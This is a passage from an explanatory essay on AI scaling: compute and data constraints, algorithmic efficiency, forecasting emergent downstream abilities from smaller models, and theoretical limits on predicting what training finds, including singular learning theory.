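At 20 tokens per weight, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, 54 times as many as the training of xAI's Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists in a recent summary. By the corrected formula, that increase is enough for roughly one more halving of the reducible loss, if all the compute goes into pretraining. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for the stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, so the multiple could be anywhere from 6 to 600.

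Money is the next constraint. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total, by using a larger share of the chips. Once the leading companies use most of the chips, fourfold growth would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips.

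Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. To keep up the pace after that, they would need even more chips and electricity. AI data centres could already draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which matches New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, while the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months. Efficiency gains alone therefore cannot sustain the growth, although power has not stopped it so far.

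### Getting more from the same compute

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. By one well-known estimate, they made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many individual improvements on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more at larger scales: the move from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, and the move from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's.

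The move from LSTMs to transformers is especially relevant to whether capability has a ceiling, because it suggests that a new architecture can change the exponent in the scaling law as well as the constants. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. If a future design doubled the exponent of 0.154, halving the reducible loss would take about 9.5 times the compute instead of 90 times. However, the evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to larger ones.

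Estimates of efficiency gains based on test scores vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about four or five a year, but its intervals run from one or two to ten. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released up to March 2025. Improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over about two years, while the compute used to train the best models grew about 5,000-fold. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. However, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. Efficiency gains therefore did more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to produce new ones, at least before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

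Developers can also train on synthetic data, which models generate. There is no comparable yearly rate for how much human text it can replace. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) warns that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language, though this matters less in mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

Models can also improve without a larger pretraining run by using more computation when they answer. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models also receive more reinforcement learning, so longer answers alone don't explain the difference. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. When the price per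 token falls tenfold, a model can write ten times as many steps for the same money.

### Why people need less data

By far the largest saving would come from learning as efficiently as people do. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an imaginary sceptic complains that language models have trained on as much data as a person would see in 20,000 years and still reason poorly.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern finds problems with all the usual explanations. People learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words, but training networks on several kinds of data has not changed their scaling exponents much. The senses take in an enormous amount of data, but most of it is repetitive, and blind or deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence. Having a body may help, but training on robot data has not made models better at other tasks.

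Children can also choose what to learn about, which in theory is much more efficient than reading everything. Gwern doubts that they choose well, since they may watch the same video hundreds of times, and he once spent weeks making Mario jump into a pit because he liked the sound effect. It is also unclear whether the brain has a better design, since researchers have not found a biologically plausible learning rule that clearly beats the one used in deep learning, and the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

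Gwern himself proposes that the brain is an extremely large network, with very roughly 100 trillion connections, that learns in big steps from a small but varied set of experiences. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly for a long time before it found a solution that generalised well. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same loss. This fits Gwern's proposal, though he considers it unlikely. He suggests testing it by training models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps at high learning rates.

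The gap is also smaller in some direct comparisons. For example, a trained model can learn to translate an unfamiliar language from one grammar book. Patel adds that people start with knowledge that evolution has built into their genes. This can't explain the whole gap, however, because, as Sutskever points out, evolution cannot have prepared anyone for programming.

Patel's sceptic concludes that models are not really generalising, and that a new architecture would need to be a bigger advance than the transformer was. His imaginary believer replies that there is plenty of room to improve, because much of the training data is irrelevant text from shopping sites and predicting the next token is a poor match for the work people want done. Both views are reasonable. We know from the brain that much more efficient learning is possible, but not whether better data and larger networks would achieve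 it or whether researchers are missing an idea.

### From a price to a ceiling

A scaling law can show that a method is becoming too expensive. Using Hoffmann's recipe and public human text, developers could probably halve the reducible loss about once more before needing new data or a better method. That is a serious practical limit on pretraining. But we can't infer much from it about what deep learning can do in principle, because in the formula more compute and data always help, and its constants describe only one way of training.

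People have mistaken high costs for limits before. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) calculated that lowering the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion. They concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets on its current path, but allowed that better methods might. On one measure, halving the error took about 500 times as much compute, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 16 times.

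Patel's sceptic estimated that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 operations. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take more than 100,000 years to do that many. Yet in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by one of its models. The sceptic had assumed that the ability would have to come from predicting human text better and better, but developers had since added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought.

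The case for a practical ceiling would be much stronger if spending stopped growing and, for several years, neither better algorithms nor extra computation when running the models made up for it. Even then, a more efficient way of learning could lower the cost of improvement again.

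## Predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones

Before paying to train a larger model, a developer can use the loss formula to estimate how well it will predict text. But the developer mostly wants to know whether the model can debug a program or solve an exam problem. Researchers call these downstream tasks, and scores on them have been much harder to predict than the loss.

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so luck on any one token hardly affects it. It also reflects every small increase in the probability the model gives the right token. A test score usually counts only completely right answers, often on just a few hundred questions.

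### The GPT-4 forecasts

A large focus of OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was "building a deep learning stack that scales predictably", according to its 2023 report on the model (quoted in Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). OpenAI trained much smaller models, fitted a curve to their losses and extrapolated it to predict GPT-4's loss.

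OpenAI also forecast results on part of HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short programs and a computer checks whether they work. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that this forecast relied on models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the ordinary score. On a logarithmic scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in ten to ten in ten. The rare successes of small models can therefore show a trend that would be hard to see in their ordinary scores, which are all close to zero.

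The forecast was for an average over many problems. On some individual problems, larger models did worse than smaller ones, even though the average improved smoothly.

### Emergent abilities

A year earlier, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which extrapolation would have failed. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute grows, sometimes by several factors of ten, the score stays close to random guessing and then rises well above it. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the scale at which each ability first appeared.

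| Ability | Model family | Training operations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Benefiting from a chain of thought on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

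The last example, a test called Word in Context, shows how easily people can mistake a lack of scale for a flaw in the method. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one example in the prompt. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a change to the architecture or the objective, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

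The same ability can have different thresholds in different models. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the thresholds, and in some cases another team reached the same ability with a smaller model. For example, one group found that training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. Soon afterwards, other researchers got this training to work in smaller models with a different architecture.

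### Whether the metric creates the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. Under exact-match scoring, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right, the expected score is

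p^10

The score is 0.1% when p = 0.5, 35% when p = 0.9, and 90% when p = 0.99. The model's accuracy on each token may have improved steadily, but the graph of its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

A short test makes the rise look even more sudden. On a 200-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has about an 82% chance of getting none right, and would then seem to lack the ability completely.

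Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many changes it would take to correct each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, the sharp jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept exact-match scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. The researchers also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

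They acknowledged that the tokens in an answer are not independent, but their formula still matched the general shape of the results. Wei and colleagues had also recognised that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers had improved while the scores were still close to random, but they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise.

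*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a smoother metric can also mislead, by showing improvement when a model has learned nothing about the task. One metric Schaeffer and colleagues used was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. Suppose one model always puts 100% on option A of four, and another always puts 25% on each. If the right answers are spread evenly, the first model averages 1.5 and the second 0.75. The second scores much better, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper also reports that some abilities appear only once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when they are measured with continuous metrics.

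The metric therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, reaches the same conclusion. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations during a single training run. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how the network works.

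*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer metric. The answer hardly matters to someone who needs correct sums. A ten-digit total with one wrong digit is still wrong, so they need to know when the exact-match score will rise.

In the simplest case, a researcher could use the formula to predict this by measuring p in small models, extrapolating it to the large one and raising the result to the tenth power. But a small error in p can cause a large error in the predicted score. If the forecast for p is 0.90 and the true value is 0.93, the predicted score is 35% and the actual score is 48%. With 100 tokens, a forecast of 0.990 gives 37%, while a true value of 0.995 gives 61%.

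### Why wrong answers matter

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues traced how a model's probabilities turn into a score on such a test. Suppose a model puts 40% on the right option out of four. If it splits the other 60% evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts 50% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even a perfect forecast of the 40% would not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

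Scale can make both right and wrong answers more likely, because a better model shifts probability from implausible text to plausible answers, including wrong ones. For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 0.1% and a plausible wrong one 0.2%, with most of the rest going to text outside the options. A larger model might give them 1% and 3%, which makes the right answer ten times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one.

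The researchers measured this in five families of models on twelve well-known tests. On the science exam ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Once they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, the correlation was that high for only 40% of the questions. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

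Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. If probability shifts from one wrong option to another, the score may change or stay the same, depending on whether either option was close to beating the right one. The researchers suggested forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They left open whether this would work, because the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several factors of ten even when the probability of the right one is the same.

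### How often the trend holds

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from pretraining loss. They found a smooth curve that could be extrapolated for only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to extrapolate from, or showed no trend.

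The text used to measure the loss could even reverse a conclusion. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions about conversations. Among models with the same loss, those trained on one collection seemed better when the researchers measured the loss on C4, and those trained on the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

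Whether a clear trend appeared also depended on the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options. On a reading test, one study showed no apparent trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, were more successful. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights and predicted scores on twelve tests directly from training compute C, without using the loss. If Q is the share of correct answers, after adjusting for guessing, their formula is

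−log Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each test. Suppose that ten times as much compute halves −log Q on some test. A model that scores 1% would then score 10% with ten times the compute, 32% with a hundred times and 56% with a thousand times. The formula can therefore produce a steep rise in the score from a smooth underlying trend.

The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit the curve. The largest average error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

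But the conditions were much more favourable than in Lourie's data. The Apple researchers kept the training data and the ratio of data to weights fixed, and they fitted each curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance. Their results show that developers can often predict how an ability will improve once models have it. Smaller models do not yet show an emergent ability, so this method would have nothing to fit. Lourie and colleagues limited their conclusion to current practice, because better methods might make prediction more reliable, just as they once made training neural networks more reliable.

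### Equal loss and equal abilities

If developers cannot predict abilities directly, they could try to predict the loss very accurately and infer the abilities from it. *Small-Scale Experiments: Are We There Yet?*, the October 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues mentioned earlier, examines how well this can work.

Much of the difficulty with small models comes from their sensitivity to training settings such as the learning rate. For models with 4 million weights, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. The researchers therefore had to try 256 settings per model size to get an accurate scaling law. Trying that many is feasible because a model with 4 million weights trains in under an hour on one graphics card. Training one model with a billion weights takes as much compute as training about 65,000 of these.

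Even a good law becomes less reliable further from the data. The main reason is that small models are far above the loss floor, so they provide little information about where it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, and one with ten times the compute has a loss of 2.6. A curve with a floor of 1.6 and another with a floor of 2.0 can both fit these results exactly. If the remaining loss shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, they predict:

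| Compute | Loss with a floor of 1.6 | Loss with a floor of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 2.36 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 2.13 |

The final difference of 0.17 is several times the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, which had noticeably different abilities.

The researchers ran into this problem when they compared two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale values between layers. When they let each design have its own floor, they predicted that the design that had done worse in their experiments would eventually overtake the other. When they assumed that both had the same floor, they predicted that it never would. They trusted the results near the data and chose the design that had done better there.

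Their method also uses a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if their sizes, architectures and training settings differ. In their own comparison, the researchers plotted scores on a few easy tests against loss, and both transformer designs fell on the same curve.

This helps developers choose between designs, because the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also needs less compute to reach the matching abilities. But developers can't use it to work out what those abilities are. If the best model so far has a loss of 2.1, nobody has seen what a model with a loss of 1.9 trained on the same data can do. Once someone has trained and tested one, the result should apply to other models that reach 1.9 on that data.

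Loss becomes a less reliable guide to ability when models are trained on different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families, which differed in data and later training. The models' loss on ordinary web text was a poor guide to how they ranked on difficult tests, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers then ran worked solutions through each model and recorded measures such as how highly it ranked the next token of the solution and how uncertain it was. Even a model that cannot yet solve a problem may rank the correct next token highly. A combination of these measures gave a correlation of 0.81 on tests that the researchers had not used to choose it.

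An average loss also discards information. Two models can have the same average when one is moderately good at everything and the other is excellent at prose and poor at code. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's test scores from its scores so far and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 tokens. Given data from the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks during the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The usual curve based on average loss had an error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The usual curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones.

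However, this forecast follows a single model through its training, so early scores are available. There are none for a larger model that nobody has started to train.

### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful scores from models that fail a test completely. They make the test easier by giving the models part of the solution, and then estimate how a larger model would do without help.

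The researchers start with a test that has a worked solution for every problem, and set a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

- showing the model the first part of the solution, without the final answer;
- showing the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden;
- letting a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token that the smaller one writes.

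For the third kind of help, the teacher and the smaller model each score every possible next token, and the researchers add H times the teacher's score to the smaller model's score. As H grows, the teacher's scores dominate and all the small models do about equally well, so the useful measurement is how large H must be for each one to reach that level.

The researchers then tested every small model at many hint levels. In one model family, Delphi, models trained with less than 10^22 operations got 0.5% to 2% of GSM8K problems right without help. When the researchers showed them the solutions with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at each hint level.

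Next, they fit a single S-shaped curve to all the scores. Its main ingredient is the sum

β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃

where C is training compute and the βs are fitted constants. A higher sum means a higher score, so a hint has the same effect as a certain increase in compute. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8. Raising H by 0.25 then adds 2 to the sum, as much as multiplying the compute by ten. A model trained with 10^20 operations and given a hint level of 0.75 would score the same as one trained with 10^23 operations and given no hint. The small model's score with the hint therefore provides an estimate for the large model without one. The complete formula also has a minimum score, for models too weak to show any progress, and a maximum.

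To make the forecast, the researchers put the larger model's compute into the formula and set H to zero. Using a teacher and Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many. The model scored 25.9%, within three percentage points of the forecast. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

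Hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3 across the Delphi models and four other families, on school mathematics, competition mathematics and a set of very difficult expert questions. Some of the standard forecasts were very inaccurate because they had almost no data to fit. For example, the standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would score near 100% in competition mathematics, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by three points.

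This is the best evidence so far that small models contain information about abilities they do not yet show. It also weakens the idea that emergent abilities are inherently unpredictable, since a score that stays near zero over most of the range of model sizes can become predictable with a better measurement.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The large models already existed, and the researchers had examined scores across the whole range of sizes when they chose the shape of the curve, so this was not a true advance forecast. Delphi was also the only family designed to study scaling. The accuracy of the forecasts with a teacher depended on training several copies of most models from different random starting points. With one copy at each level of compute, the average error for Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The forecasts were poor when the researchers used teachers from within the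 other families.

### What a forecast needs

Hints require reference solutions, or a teacher that is already much better at the task. The method therefore suits a developer that wants to know when its next model will match abilities that people or other models already have. It is much less useful for predicting new abilities. For example, nobody can use hints from a proof to forecast when a model will settle an open conjecture, because no proof exists yet. Van Adrichem and colleagues themselves expect it to get harder to write tests that have verified, readable solutions and that the best models have not already mastered.

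Testing can be expensive even when solutions exist. The researchers estimate that one attempt at a UK government exercise in autonomous hacking costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. They suggest that a hint for such a task could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it, but they have not tried this. Their experiments used problems that a model answers in a single response.

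The larger model also needs to follow the same recipe as the smaller ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well this assumption holds across thousands of models from many developers. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score that only 2% of models would exceed, then checked how many models released over the next few months exceeded it. On four of six tests, the share stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. In difficult mathematics, new models kept exceeding the estimated score more often than expected, so the best score for a given amount of compute was rising.

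Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has changed the training recipe in this way, and it works particularly well in mathematics. A developer who extrapolated only from pretrained models would have missed its effect, even with an accurate curve.

All of these methods also need a test for the ability being predicted. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers probably did not know all the tasks that language models could do from a few examples, because developers had not explicitly trained the models on those tasks. Developers can write more tests and look for early signs of any ability that someone has thought of. But an ability that nobody has thought of has no score to extrapolate and no solution to hint at, so people can discover it only by trying out the finished model.

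## Why theory does not say which program training will find

Developers extrapolate from smaller models because no theory lets them predict what a trained network will do from the data, architecture and optimiser. Training itself poses more serious obstacles to such a theory than computer science does. Some writers argue that computer science rules out any such theory, but their arguments prove less than they seem to.

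### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that if a property of behaviour holds for some programs and not others, no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it holds.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program adds numbers correctly. We could take any program, A, and write a new program that runs A and then adds two numbers. The new program adds correctly only if A stops, so the checker would also determine whether A stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

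*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the theorem that no verifier can certify that an AI system will behave safely over an unlimited range of inputs. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the theorem also applies to recurrent networks, if we treat them as idealised machines.

An ordinary network is a simpler case because it takes inputs of a fixed size, does a fixed amount of computation and always stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that we could in theory test such a network on every possible input. Inputs of L bits require 2^L tests, which is about 10^236 for black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Running that many tests is impossible in practice, though not because of Rice's theorem. An agent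 that runs a model in a loop might never stop unless we limit the number of steps.

Rice's theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program, and programmers can still prove that many particular programs do what they should. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem does not generally apply to traits such as being intelligent or moral, so it may be possible to decide whether a machine has them. And the theorem is about existing programs, whereas a forecaster wants to know which program training will produce.

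### Unpredictable details and regular averages

In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) designed a list of training examples that makes gradient descent act as a computer when it goes through the list repeatedly. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed, and a few examples carry out each step of a logic circuit. They used this to prove that predicting whether one particular weight will ever become positive is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, such as finding the winner in a generalised form of chess.

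The researchers had to choose the data specially to get this result. In one of the simple models they studied, the weights also end up close to the best solution, even though their exact path is hard to predict.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, makes a broader argument from computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what many systems will do is to run them step by step. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), he describes grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. He searched for an arrangement of rules that would make a pattern last exactly 50 steps by repeatedly changing one cell's rule at random and keeping any change that did not make the result worse.

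The search succeeded, but different random changes led to different solutions, most of them so complicated that they seemed to just happen to work. The search usually missed a simple solution that needed the second rule in only one cell. Wolfram compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He concludes that machine learning will have no general science of the traditional kind.

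Wolfram also says that a system's overall behavior can be predictable even when its details are not. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but gases as a whole obey simple laws. Large learning systems often produce smooth curves too, such as the scaling laws for loss. Training also sometimes produces algorithms that people can read, such as the one some networks use for modular addition. Wolfram's argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will predict every detail of a trained network, but it leaves open whether a network's abilities can be predicted without those details, as the pressure of a gas can.

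### Runs that differ only by chance

Many programs can fit any limited set of examples, and chance can decide which one training finds. Developers start each run from a random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that networks trained on problems like modular addition with different seeds build their solutions from different mathematical components. Researchers find out which components a network uses only after training it.

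The seed can also determine whether a model gains an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually over most of the range, but the most common score jumped. Models with one layer always failed, however wide they were, so the task also requires a minimum depth.

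This could make an ability seem to emerge at an almost arbitrary scale. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four increasing sizes, with a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of success. The probability that the ability first appears is 10% at the smallest size, 27% at the second, 38% at the third and 23% at the largest. The developer would see a sudden jump in each case, although the chance of success rises steadily with size. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous metric, so the scoring effects that Schaeffer and colleagues described cannot explain them.

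In another experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions. One rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so that "My unicorn that can fly does sing" becomes "Does my unicorn that can fly sing?" A cruder rule based on word order might move the first auxiliary instead and produce "Can my unicorn that fly does sing?" The training questions fit both kinds of rule. Of 80 six-layer models trained from different random seeds, most got every test question right, but some got every one wrong because they had learned the cruder rule.

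The researchers also tried this with Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models. They randomised the last parts of a model with 500 million weights and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some of the 80 copies scored close to zero and others at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The copies' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so they did not reveal this split.

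Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so nobody knows how much the performance of the best models depends on luck. A version with 1.5 billion weights did about as well as guessing or better with every seed, which suggests that larger models learn a given ability more reliably. Luck probably matters most for abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn.

### Small changes of settings

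Developers also choose settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes a tiny change to one of them decides whether training works. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with only 272 weights, using a separate learning rate for each of its two layers. He made images in which each point was a pair of learning rates, coloured by whether training converged or diverged. Each image covered about 17 million pairs, all with the same data and starting weights.

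The boundary between successful and failed training was a fractal, with new detail at every magnification across a more than ten-billion-fold range, so close to the boundary, changing the tenth decimal place of a learning rate can make training fail. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports similar boundaries for transformers. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a simple ripple to a smooth loss function can produce a fractal boundary.

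Developers can avoid most of this trouble by staying away from the boundary, for instance with a lower learning rate, but Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings are usually near it. His experiments show that training can be extremely sensitive, but they tested only whether the loss fell or diverged. The evidence that abilities depend on chance comes from experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues.

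### Singular learning theory

The most developed theory of which solution learning favours is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. It describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner considers every setting of the weights at once and gives more probability to those that fit the data better. A solution is then a whole region of similar settings. After n examples, each solution has a score called its free energy, which is approximately

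F = n × L + λ × log n

where L is the solution's average loss, log is the natural logarithm and λ is the learning coefficient. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. For example, a network might have two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a small circle that covers about 0.008% of all settings. If the loss is just a², b can take any value, and the good settings form a strip that covers 1%. Making the limit on the loss 100 times smaller shrinks the circle's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. The area is proportional to the limit raised to the power λ, so λ is 1 for the circle and 1/2 for the strip.

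In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of weights. It is usually lower in neural networks, because many weights can change without affecting the output. We can therefore think of λ as effective complexity, roughly half the number of weights that a solution uses. This gives a mathematically precise form to Lucius's argument that simple solutions take up more of the space of weights.

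Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's, but its complexity, λ, is higher by 20. B's lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.01 × n relative to A's, and its greater complexity raises it by 20 × log n. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives the odds between the two solutions as e raised to the power of the difference in their free energies.

| Examples | B's gain from lower loss | B's cost from complexity | Which solution the learner favours |
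|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 18,000 | 180 | 196 | A, by about 9 million to one |
| 20,000 | 200 | 198 | B, by about 7 to one |
| 22,000 | 220 | 200 | B, by about 500 million to one |

B becomes more probable than A near 20,000 examples. Nothing in the formula changes abruptly, but the learner goes from nearly certain of A to nearly certain of B within a few thousand examples. If B can do something that A cannot, the ability will seem to appear suddenly.

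*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a tiny network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon and ignores the sixth, with λ = 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a lower loss but a higher λ of 8.5. The theory predicted that the hexagon would replace the pentagon at about 600 examples, and in simulations of Bayesian learning it did so between 600 and 700.

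### Why the formula does not give a forecast

We could calculate the figure of 20,000 only because we already knew B's loss and λ. A developer who has trained on 10,000 examples has seen solution A and may not know that B exists. Even if the developer suspects that something like B exists, a modest error in estimating its loss greatly changes the predicted point at which it takes over. If B's loss were lower than A's by 0.005 instead of 0.01, B would take over near 43,000 examples.

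Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for some small or simple networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper limit, for networks far simpler than a language model. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling settings around a solution that training has reached. These estimates can help explain a change that has happened, but researchers cannot make them for a solution that nobody has found.

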